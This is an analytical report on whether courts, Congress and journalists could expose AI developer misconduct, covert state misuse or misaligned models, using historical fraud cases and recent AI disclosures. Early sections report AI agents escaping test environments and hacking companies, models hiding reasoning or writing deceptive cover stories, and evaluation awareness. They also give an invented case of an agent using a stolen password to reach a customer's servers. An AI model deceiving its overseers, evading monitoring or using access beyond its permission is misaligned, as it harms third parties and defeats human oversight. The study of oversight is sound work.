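# Could Courts, Legislators and Journalists Equipped with AI Uncover AI Misuse or Misaligned Systems?

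## What would have to be found, and who holds the evidence

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. The developer adjusts the weights by running the program on huge amounts of text and other data and then rewarding it for good results. Because no engineer writes the behaviour line by line, even the developer learns what a model will do mostly by testing it and watching it work. Early products answered questions in a chat window. Developers now also sell agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. They use agents for their own research too.

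These companies know far more about their systems than outsiders do, and in the United States they still largely check themselves. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed an AI accord with President Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it focuses largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful.

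If the companies' own checks fail, and the executive branch is unwilling to act or is itself the wrongdoer, it falls to courts, legislators and journalists to uncover AI misuse or misaligned systems. How well they could do this, and how much their own AI tools would help, depends on what there is to find and who has the evidence.

### Three things to detect

In the familiar case of developer misconduct, people at a company know that a product is dangerous, or that they have broken a rule, and hide it. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of tobacco companies, which had data on the harm but made fraudulent claims about safety for about fifty years. A possible AI example dates from August 2024, when two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, alleged in a letter to Californian policymakers that the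 company had deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of internal safety procedures. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) includes the letter in a list of insiders' warnings. Studying GPT-4 could not settle that claim, because the evidence would be approvals, dates and emails showing whether staff followed the written procedure.

Covert state misuse means that officials secretly use an AI system to do harm or break the law, for instance to watch people without legal authority. The public examples are mostly accusations. In November 2026 Representative Delia Ramirez and 26 other House Democrats wrote to twelve technology contractors of the Department of Homeland Security, including the data-analysis company Palantir and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI. The letter covered the companies' contracts, their handling of data and their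 nondisclosure agreements, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Ramirez has alleged "illegal and unconstitutional surveillance", and the companies' answers would be part of the evidence for or against that charge. In a case like this plenty of people know what is happening, but secrecy rules and contracts keep them quiet.

Dangerous model behaviour is different because perhaps nobody knows about it. A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. In August 2026, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). One of 23 questions that House Democrats put to OpenAI was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its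 constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*), and an honest executive might be unable to answer it.

Anderljung and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate two jobs for outside scrutiny, checking what developers claim and finding what developers themselves have missed. The old methods work for the first job, since a person who knows can confess, leak or contradict himself under oath. For the second, there may be no such person and no incriminating memo, only traces left by the system, and those may mislead. Developers watch for trouble partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from anonymous sources that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their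 reasoning or written a deceptive "cover story". Some cases fall between the two jobs because, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, developers may have an incentive to stay unaware of problems. A court might blame a company for choosing not to run a test, but there would be no test results to examine.

### Four steps to exposure

Wrongdoing or danger becomes known only when a record of it exists, someone outside obtains the record, someone recognises what it means, and someone can prove it. An invented case shows how each of these steps can fail.

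Suppose a developer called Larkfield lets an AI agent maintain its software overnight. The agent runs short of computing power, finds an engineer's password in a file, uses it to log in to a customer's servers, and runs its job there. Two days later the engineer notices a login under her name that she didn't make and tells her manager in a chat message. The manager, who has a product launch in a week, replies that they will look into it afterwards, but nobody does.

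At this point the record consists of the agent's log, the login entry and the two messages. But if Larkfield deletes logs after thirty days and its chat program deletes messages after seven, the company will have none of this after a month, and the only remaining evidence may be a login entry on the customer's servers.

Someone outside then has to obtain the evidence that is left. The engineer might resign and give a reporter her screenshots, or the customer might sue over an unexplained bill and demand the logs. Even then, the logs would be hard to interpret. The login is under the engineer's name, so a lawyer reading several hundred thousand entries would probably assume a person had logged in, unless he compared the login time with the agent's log and found the same password there.

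The last step is proof, and Larkfield may answer that the engineer logged in herself and faked her screenshots. The customer's server entry, which Larkfield could not have altered, would do much to rebut that defence when compared with the agent's log. It would not help against the manager, because only the chat messages prove that he knew. The agent's act was dangerous model behaviour and the manager's silence was misconduct, and evidence of one does little to prove the other. If the engineer had not noticed the login, the agent would still have broken in, but there would have been no misconduct and nobody to leak anything.

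The chance of exposure is the product of four probabilities: that a record exists (p₁), that an outsider obtains it if it does (p₂), that someone then recognises what it shows (p₃), and that someone can then prove it (p₄). With made-up values of 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the chance is 4%. An AI tool that spotted every buried clue would raise p₃ to 1 and double the chance to 8%. Even if proof were also certain, the chance would be only 16%, because the record must exist and an outsider must still obtain it. Better analysis could raise that limit mainly by raising p₂, since a lawyer who understands an early clue knows what to demand next.

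### The records and who holds them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of AI companies, lists sources that an auditor might ask for, from the model itself to board minutes, escalation threads and casual conversations with staff. The main written and stored sources fall into six groups.

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it | Who holds it | What an outsider sees by default |
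|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model can do, and with close study something of why | The developer | Nothing, unless the developer publishes them |
| Training data | What the model learned from | The developer; suppliers hold their own part | A general description at most |
| Logs (stored records of what users asked and what a model answered or did) | What actually happened, and when | The developer; business customers and agencies may keep copies | Each user's own conversations |
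| Evaluation results | What the developer knew about a danger | The developer; outside testers hold their own | Results the developer chooses to publish |
| Internal messages, reports and minutes | Who knew and who decided | The developer; staff may have some on their phones | Nothing |
| Access and computing records | Who or what ran a model, and on how much hardware | The developer; a cloud provider may hold some | Nothing |

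Most outside testers have only black-box access, which means they can query a model and read its outputs. Developers rarely grant white-box access, which extends to the weights, the model's internal activity and the training data. Published test results are a poor substitute because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, readers can rarely tell from public information under exactly what conditions a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld bad findings. Even an auditor allowed inside the company faces what they call the completeness problem, the difficulty of confirming that the company has shown every relevant system.

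Developers may also be publishing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on a hundred indicators of openness. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from rewritten indicators and a different set of companies, but some of it is real. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies said least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. Evidence of covert misuse would appear in that last area.

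Outsiders see even less of internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. When a company sells a model, it draws complaints from users and scrutiny from researchers, competitors and newspapers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that internal use produces no such signals, although the models often run with fewer safeguards and with access to the company's own code. The definition of internal deployment is also open to argument. Meta counts only models "exclusively available to Meta personnel", according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). By that definition, a model that writes much of a company's training code no longer counts once the company starts to sell it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026)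 therefore defines internal deployment by the task and includes models that outsiders can also use.

New laws require developers to report some of this evidence. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and to report serious incidents within fifteen days. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours. The summaries are confidential, and Kwon and Casper add that neither law gives the state the underlying test data or an independent way to verify what a company writes. This is a serious weakness if disclosure works only where an agency has the expertise to verify it, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an early essay on AI rules. They found no US agency well placed to audit AI.

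Researchers who want developers to disclose more mostly propose giving the sensitive information to regulators and approved experts. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing details of training runs only with government bodies, and information on risks and incidents also with other developers and independent specialists. Neither group includes litigants or reporters. Charnock and colleagues would give the public only high-level or redacted summaries, because competitors and attackers read public documents too. Private arrangements of this sort already produce results. Anthropic let a staff member of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking part of its internal monitoring of its agents, and he found several new vulnerabilities.

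### What courts, legislatures and journalists can obtain

Courts can compel companies to disclose evidence. In a US civil lawsuit this happens mainly through discovery, the stage at which each side can force the other to hand over relevant evidence, including emails, databases and sworn answers from executives. A judge can penalise a company that refuses, and judges have already ordered AI developers to produce records. But courts don't look for wrongdoing on their own. Before discovery starts, somebody has to bring a case, show that they were injured and usually persuade the judge that the claim is plausible. Larkfield's customer would have no case if it never noticed the strange login. A judge may also issue a protective order limiting who can see the evidence, which can keep what the lawyers learn from the public.

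Legislatures can compel evidence too, though in the US Congress the majority party in practice controls the power to subpoena (to order someone to testify or produce documents), and the minority can only ask. House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter with 23 questions to answer by 24 August 2026. The letter had no legal force, and Stanciuc reported that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could bring about the sworn hearing they wanted. After the midterm elections, the power passes to the Democrats on 3 January 2027. Sworn testimony can produce admissions. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, answered questions from House committee leaders under oath for nearly twelve hours in December 2026. One of them, Gregory Meeks, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China in violation of export rules, which he used to deny. WXXI News' *Lawmakers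 describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) also quotes the committee's Republican chairman, who said that the most frequent replies were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". Huang told the committees that he had been regularly deleting messages, including some with the president, and promised to keep them in future. Unlike courts and reporters, a legislature can also pass a law that obliges companies to create and keep a record in the first place.

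Journalists cannot compel anyone to provide evidence. They can request documents from government agencies under freedom-of-information laws, but these laws exempt classified material and trade secrets and do not cover a private company's own files. They can also test public products. Otherwise they depend on what people choose to give them. Mills based her account of unreleased models on more than two dozen sources, a large number for such a story. Both companies sent her comments, but the passages she printed did not address the claim about hidden reasoning. Portfolio pointed out that her article contained no comparable series of measurements showing how far control over the models had slipped, which made the employees' fears hard for outsiders to assess.

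## How past wrongdoing by companies and intelligence agencies came out

Outsiders uncovered serious wrongdoing without AI in three cases involving companies and two involving American intelligence agencies, all with enough surviving evidence to follow them through the four steps. In each case people inside knew what was happening, so these cases resemble developer misconduct and covert state misuse more than a misaligned system that nobody has noticed. Volkswagen is the closest to an unnoticed misaligned system, because outsiders caught it by measuring what its cars did.

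### Tobacco

By the 1950s American cigarette companies had written evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1955 a scientist at R.J. Reynolds compiled studies of the link, including a finding that heavy smokers had about fifty times the risk of non-smokers. In 1958 three British scientists visited almost every American tobacco company and reported that, with one exception, the people they met believed smoking caused the disease. The companies kept telling the public that the link was unproven, and both papers stayed in their files for about forty years. This account comes from *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999), a speech by one of the lawyers who got the papers released. Her account of the legal fight is partisan, but anyone can now read the papers.

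Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954. In the first three decades they obtained almost no internal documents, and in the 1980s they got about 1.7 million pages. In 1994, about 4,000 pages leaked. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, had copied them. Many lawyers thought these were enough, but the state of Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross, which sued that year to recover the cost of treating smokers, demanded the rest.

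The plaintiffs got about 35 million pages in four years, and the companies resisted throughout. The companies' lawyers claimed not to understand phrases such as "smoking and health". The plaintiffs especially wanted the indexes these lawyers had made of their clients' files, since an index shows what to ask for. Getting them took sixteen months and eight orders from the trial court, and the companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court. Walburn's team read the collection one page at a time, including thousands of pages about tobacco beetles, and copied one or two per cent of it. Near the end of the trial, the companies also had to hand over about 40,000 documents for which they had claimed legal privilege. The courts had found that many of these contained science and no legal advice, and that others fell under an exception for continuing crime or fraud.

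The papers surprised even Richard Hurt, who directed the Mayo Clinic's Nicotine Dependence Center and was the state's first witness. He testified that he "had not even dreamed" the companies had done so much work on nicotine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Papers Surprised Him, Expert Says*. So a leading expert with access to all the published research had not worked out what the companies knew.

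The tobacco companies settled the Minnesota case for $7 billion just before the jury began deliberating, according to Ciresi Conlin's *State of Minnesota & Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers. MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008) reports that the companies said they could not get a fair trial in the state. The settlement also required them to set up a public depository for the documents, and in 2006 a federal judge relied heavily on the industry's own papers when she ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

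The public collection still has gaps. In one handwritten note, a Philip Morris research official told colleagues to send documents to Cologne and said he would destroy important letters after acting on them. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a study of the industry's lobbying bodies, describes its findings as conservative because the companies had a history of destroying documents. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* reports that the companies still withhold some key documents as privileged or confidential.

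### DuPont and PFOA

In 1998 Wilbur Tennant, a farmer in West Virginia, asked Rob Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer, to find out why his cattle were dying. The farm lay next to a landfill owned by the chemical company DuPont. Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies, sued DuPont in 1999. A team of vets chosen by DuPont and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then blamed the deaths on poor care.

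In 2000 Bilott noticed an unfamiliar name, PFOA, in a letter DuPont had sent to the agency. DuPont had used the chemical to make Teflon since 1951. Because it was in use before the 1976 law on toxic substances, regulators had never reviewed it, and they relied on manufacturers to report any danger. An outsider had no reason to test the water for it. Bilott asked DuPont for every document about PFOA, and when the company refused, he obtained a court order. According to Nathaniel Rich's 2016 profile of Bilott in the New York Times Magazine, there were dozens of boxes holding more than 110,000 unsorted pages, and Bilott spent months arranging them by date on his office floor.

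The pages, once put in order, showed that DuPont's researchers had found in 1961 that PFOA enlarged animals' livers. By 1984 the company knew PFOA had reached the local water supply. In 1991 it set an internal safety limit for PFOA in drinking water and found three times that amount in one nearby district's water.

In March 2001 Bilott sent regulators a 972-page letter with the evidence. DuPont asked a court to silence him and lost. The EPA accused the company of concealing what it knew, and in 2005 DuPont paid $16.5 million without admitting liability. The documents could not show whether the chemical had made people ill, because DuPont had never properly studied the neighbours. A separate class action paid for blood samples from about 69,000 residents and for a panel of epidemiologists, who in 2012 reported probable links to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. Juries began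 finding DuPont liable in 2015. DuPont had kept the secret for about forty years, and proving harm took more than ten years after that.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold its "clean diesel" cars in the United States from 2008. On the road they emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which are harmful pollutants, than the law allowed. The engine software recognised the official laboratory test from the steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure. It ran the pollution controls in full during the test and cut them back otherwise, so repeating the test would not have revealed the excess emissions.

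Researchers caught Volkswagen's emissions fraud without looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable instruments in three cars in 2013 and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests.

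The engineers published their odd results in May 2014, but these did not prove cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator retested the cars, and they still failed. Volkswagen admitted cheating in September 2015, after the state and the EPA made clear they would not approve its 2016 models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to charges that included obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents.

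Volkswagen's emissions cheating stayed secret for about seven years after the first sales, or nine years after engineers began designing the software in 2006. It could have come out sooner. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre published road measurements showing that diesel cars' emissions were several times the legal limits. But European law required only laboratory tests, and no authority treated the gap between road and laboratory results as a sign of fraud.

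Volkswagen's software is the closest precedent for evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. The road test caught the software because it was built to recognise one fixed test routine. A model that could recognise many kinds of test would be harder to catch by changing the test.

### COINTELPRO

In 1956 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) began a series of secret programmes, called COINTELPRO, to disrupt domestic political groups. Its targets included the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan, and civil rights and antiwar organisations. Agents sent anonymous letters, spread false rumours and tried to get people sacked. They wrote much of this down, because field offices generally needed approval from headquarters for each operation.

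On 8 March 1971, a small group of antiwar activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than a thousand documents. They mailed copies to journalists and members of Congress. Two of the members of Congress gave their copies to the FBI. The Washington Post published a story about the documents on 24 March, although the Attorney General had asked it not to.

One of the stolen papers was a routing slip with the word "COINTELPRO" on it, which meant nothing to the burglars or the Post. Carl Stern, a reporter at NBC, asked the government what the word meant. When officials refused to tell him, he sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and in December 1973, nearly three years after the burglary, he obtained the first documents that explained it.

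A Senate committee provided proof of COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret program to disrupt domestic political groups. The Senate set up the committee under Frank Church in January 1975, after Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on Americans. It could subpoena witnesses, and its staff read the agencies' files. Its final report in 1976 described more than 2,000 COINTELPRO operations. The committee also established that in 1964 the FBI had sent Martin Luther King secret recordings of his private life with an anonymous letter, which he took as an invitation to kill himself. COINTELPRO had stayed hidden for fifteen years, until burglars took files from an FBI office in 1971, and the full account came five years later. The FBI never identified the burglars, but several came forward in 2014 in a book by Betty Medsger, who had written the Washington Post's first story on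 the files.

### NSA surveillance

After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without the court warrants that a 1978 law required. The administration briefed a few leaders in Congress. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, could do very little with the information. He wrote to the Vice President in 2003 that he could not properly evaluate the programme because secrecy rules kept him from consulting staff or lawyers.

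In December 2005, James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of the New York Times revealed the NSA's warrantless eavesdropping programme, which had been running for four years. Their sources were nearly a dozen current and former officials. The newspaper had held the story for about a year at the government's request. President Bush confirmed the eavesdropping the day after the story ran, but that did not settle whether it was legal.

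The NSA was also collecting records of who called whom for a large share of the country's phone calls. USA Today reported this in 2006 from unnamed sources, but it had no document to print, and some of the phone companies disputed the story. Lawsuits over the surveillance mostly failed, because plaintiffs could not show that the agency had spied on them or because the government claimed that the evidence was a state secret. In 2008 Congress protected the phone companies from lawsuits over their role. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a related programme, five votes to four, because the plaintiffs feared surveillance but could not show that it had happened. In March James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Ron Wyden, the senator who had asked, could not publicly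 contradict him because his briefings were secret.

In June 2013 the Guardian published a secret court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. The order required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over daily records of all its customers' calls. The American Civil Liberties Union was one of those customers and now had a document showing that its records were being collected. It sued within days, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the collection programme. The programme had been secret for about twelve years before the leak, although a national newspaper had reported its outline seven years earlier.

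### People, documents and measurements

| Case | Hidden for about | Who first obtained the record | Who proved it | Where exposure started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 40 years | Recipients of a paralegal's copies, then Minnesota's lawyers | A federal court, after the Minnesota settlement | A person who copied documents |
| DuPont | 40 years | A farmer's lawyer | Regulators, a scientific panel and juries, each in part | Visible harm, then documents |
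| Volkswagen | 7 years | University engineers | Two regulators, who forced an admission | An outside measurement |
| COINTELPRO | 15 years | Burglars | A Senate committee | Stolen paper |
| NSA eavesdropping | 4 years | Two reporters | The president, by confirming it | Officials who talked |
| NSA phone records | 12 years | Reporters | A federal appeals court | A person who copied documents |

Courts and legislators did most of the work of proving wrongdoing, but they usually needed someone else to reveal the first clue. Tobacco is a partial exception, because medical researchers had publicly linked smoking to cancer and plaintiffs had been suing for decades before the 1994 leak. Even in that case, the lawyers got most of the important evidence only once they had an idea of what to ask for.

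In all of these cases except Volkswagen and DuPont, the wrongdoing came out only because someone was willing to break a rule or a confidence. Exposing Volkswagen didn't require an insider, because anyone could buy one of its cars and test it on the road. AI researchers can do something similar only with models that are available to the public.

AI tools would have helped most with the reading. Software could now sort 35 million pages in a small fraction of the time Walburn's colleagues needed, and Bilott could have had his chronology in an afternoon. It might also have partly made up for the missing indexes by spotting gaps in what the companies had handed over. But the reading took months or a few years, while the tobacco and DuPont papers had sat in company files for about forty years. An AI assistant might have made a bigger difference for Rockefeller, who already had the facts and lacked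 only expert help, but the rules that kept out his staff would probably have kept out an AI system too.

### Who finds corporate fraud

Five famous cases are too few to show which route is typical. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, Journal of Finance, 2010) starts from 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed against companies between 1996 and 2004. Lawyers file such suits almost automatically after a large fall in the share price, so the sample is unlikely to miss an important fraud that came out.

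The economists kept the 501 suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped cases that judges had dismissed, that had settled for less than $3 million, or in which the company's own managers had not started the fraud. They also dropped 14 in which the company could not have known the bad news it was accused of hiding, which left 216. For each, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had prompted the exposure. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited a story in the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than the executive Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the whistleblower.

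In 64 of the 216 cases the company itself revealed the problem, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. These were the detectors in the other 152:

| Who brought it to light | Cases | Share | Share when larger frauds count for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who bet on a falling price) | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
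| Media | 20 | 13% | 24% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Customers or competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 4% |

Law firms were first to expose the fraud in only five cases, which fits the tobacco and DuPont histories, where lawyers found the evidence to prove what other people had noticed first. The SEC, which polices this kind of fraud, was first in ten. The media did much better on large frauds, which the economists attribute to the rewards of a big scoop. Half of the twenty media cases came from the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, but four came from trade publications such as Cancer Letter and Inside Radio, whose reporters had no legal powers but knew the industries they covered well.

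Access to inside information made a potential detector about 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. The effect faded when the analysis gave larger frauds more weight, and Dyck and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of getting information matters less when the stakes are high. But they studied companies that publish quarterly accounts, which a determined reporter or short seller can analyze without a leak, so the same may not hold for the biggest AI developers.

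Rule changes also seem to have mattered. Auditors accounted for 6% of detections before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the supervision of company accounts, and 24% afterwards. However, several reforms took effect around the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of them, and the later figure is based on nine cases.

The companies settled without a verdict, so "fraud" in these numbers means alleged fraud. If an employee tipped off a reporter who kept the tip secret, the reporter would count as the discoverer, which makes the employees' share too low. The sample also includes only frauds that somebody exposed.

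### How much nobody finds

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), the same economists, Dyck, Morse and Zingales, later tried to estimate how much fraud they had missed. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, after the Enron scandal. Its clients had to find new auditors. Journalists, short sellers and the new auditors all suspected these companies and examined their accounts unusually carefully, while other companies faced roughly normal scrutiny.

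Suppose that a share F of companies commits fraud, and that in normal times a fraud has a chance d of coming out. The share of ordinary companies exposed is then F × d. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, the share exposed there is F. Dividing the first share by the second gives d, without anyone having to see the hidden frauds. With invented numbers, if 10 in every 1,000 ordinary companies were caught and 30 in every 1,000 former Andersen clients, d would be one third.

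The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, the economists found no significant evidence that they were more dishonest. The calculation also assumes that the extra scrutiny caught every fraud. This is surely false, so the method tends to overstate the chance of detection. If the new auditors caught only 30 of 45 frauds in the invented example, the true chance of detection in normal times would be 10 in 45, or 22%, instead of a third.

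The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The estimated chance of detection was 29% for securities fraud that auditors exposed, 34% for serious corrections to published accounts, 47% for shareholder suits in general and 52% for SEC enforcement cases. Their best estimate, 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), combines the first two categories, which new auditors were most likely to catch. On that basis, about two in three frauds stay hidden, and roughly 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

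The 29% rests on only 21 cases. Leaving out communication and transport companies, which were overrepresented among Andersen's clients, raises it to 59% and makes it statistically insignificant. The figure for corrections to accounts is more robust, since it rests on 168 cases and barely changes whichever industry the economists leave out. The 10% applies a detection rate for accounting problems to shareholder suits of every kind. With the suits' own rate of 47%, it would be about 7%.

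The other companies showed no clear sign of catching up from 2004 to 2006, as they should have if the extra scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that would have come anyway. New cases appeared at similar rates in both groups, although there were too few shareholder suits to be sure about those.

For accounting fraud at large public companies, 33% is the combined probability of all four steps. The rate of exposure was roughly two to three times as high at Andersen's former clients because their new auditors had a right to see the books and a strong reason to doubt them, not because they had better software.

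### Why famous cases mislead

A history of exposed secrets includes only cases that came out, so it cannot show how often secrets stay hidden. It also misleads about how long secrets last, because their full length can be measured only once they end. We know the tobacco papers stayed secret for forty years only because they were exposed. Dyck and colleagues note that Olympus, the Japanese camera maker, hid a $730 million loss for twenty years before it was caught. A company still hiding such a loss today does not appear in any statistics.

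The record is also biased in the other direction. Boards and managers stop some misconduct early, and it never reaches the public. Famous cases often lasted long and did great harm, so they are not typical even of the secrets that came out. Forty years is therefore a poor guess for the usual delay, but the cases that never came out are still missing from the record.

Some cases can never be counted because the records are gone. In 1973 CIA director Richard Helms ordered the destruction of the files on MKULTRA, a programme in which the agency had tested drugs on people, some without their knowledge, so the Church Committee could reconstruct only part of the programme. In 1977 a search turned up about 20,000 pages that had survived because the agency had misfiled them with financial records.

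Nobody has an estimate like the Andersen one for intelligence agencies. The burglary in Pennsylvania perhaps comes closest. The burglars had no particular evidence of abuse at the FBI's Media office and chose it because it was badly guarded. Its files were full of records of political surveillance, which suggested that the practice was common across the FBI, as the Senate later confirmed. But the burglary covered only one office in one year, so we can't calculate a rate from it.

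The one-third figure is probably too high for AI developers. Large public companies must publish audited accounts, and investors can make money by finding mistakes in them. Even so, the SEC failed to act on six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's enormous investment fraud. Frontier developers publish nothing comparable about their models' behaviour, and few people profit from checking it. They do attract more reporters than most companies, which should help expose large scandals. Accounting fraud also always involves someone who knows about it, whereas a developer may miss its own model's dangerous behaviour. The relevant precedent for that case is the engineers who found Volkswagen's excess emissions by testing its cars on the road, and nobody knows how many similar cases such tests would have missed.

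## What reporters, researchers and former staff have exposed about AI developers since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the modern AI industry has not existed long enough to keep secrets for decades. Most of what outsiders have learned since 2023 about developers' conduct concerns events a few weeks to a few years old. In at least twelve cases, someone revealed a specific wrong or danger that a developer had kept quiet, and eight of those cases concern only OpenAI.

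### Agreements that bought silence

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising it for the rest of his life. He refused, risking equity he had already earned, which was worth nearly $2 million according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

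In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen OpenAI's exit agreement, and that former employees would violate it just by admitting it existed. The Pixel Envy blog post *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her reports and the reply from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the clause on cancelling equity.

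Piper then published company documents that made this hard to believe. One separation letter, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. In April 2023 Altman had signed papers for the company that handles OpenAI's equity, and Business Insider reported that these contained similar powers. In a leaked message that the blogger Hasnain quotes, Kwon told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

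OpenAI released former employees from the ban on criticism within about a week of the first story. The clause had stayed out of public view for five years. People who signed it could not mention it, which kept it unusually well hidden until someone refused to sign. How much Altman knew is still disputed. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to submit their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025), and one accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about what he knew.

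In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said confidentiality agreements barred them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They asked developers to drop bans on criticism, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after that channel had failed. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

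The letter contained almost no facts about what the companies had done. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying newspaper article. He said some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories may have said so little because their agreements forbade more, or because they had little more to report, and outsiders could not tell which. Still, Warren and Trahan (2024), a US senator and a representative, cited the letter and the exit agreements when they wrote to Altman that summer.

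Google DeepMind had a similar clause in some British contracts that became public only in October 2026. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had quit over Google's military work, posted the wording of an agreement he had signed in 2024. It forbade "any criticism forever", he wrote, with no exception for legally protected disclosures. He had raised it internally in September without result. On the same day, Sofia Liguori, an engineer who was also leaving, told the BBC about her own lifelong ban, and staff who then checked their contracts found the clause too. Nine days later a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google has since removed the lifelong part from new contracts but has not amended the old ones.

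### Lapses that staff described to reporters

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details from staff discussions of its technology. Executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual.

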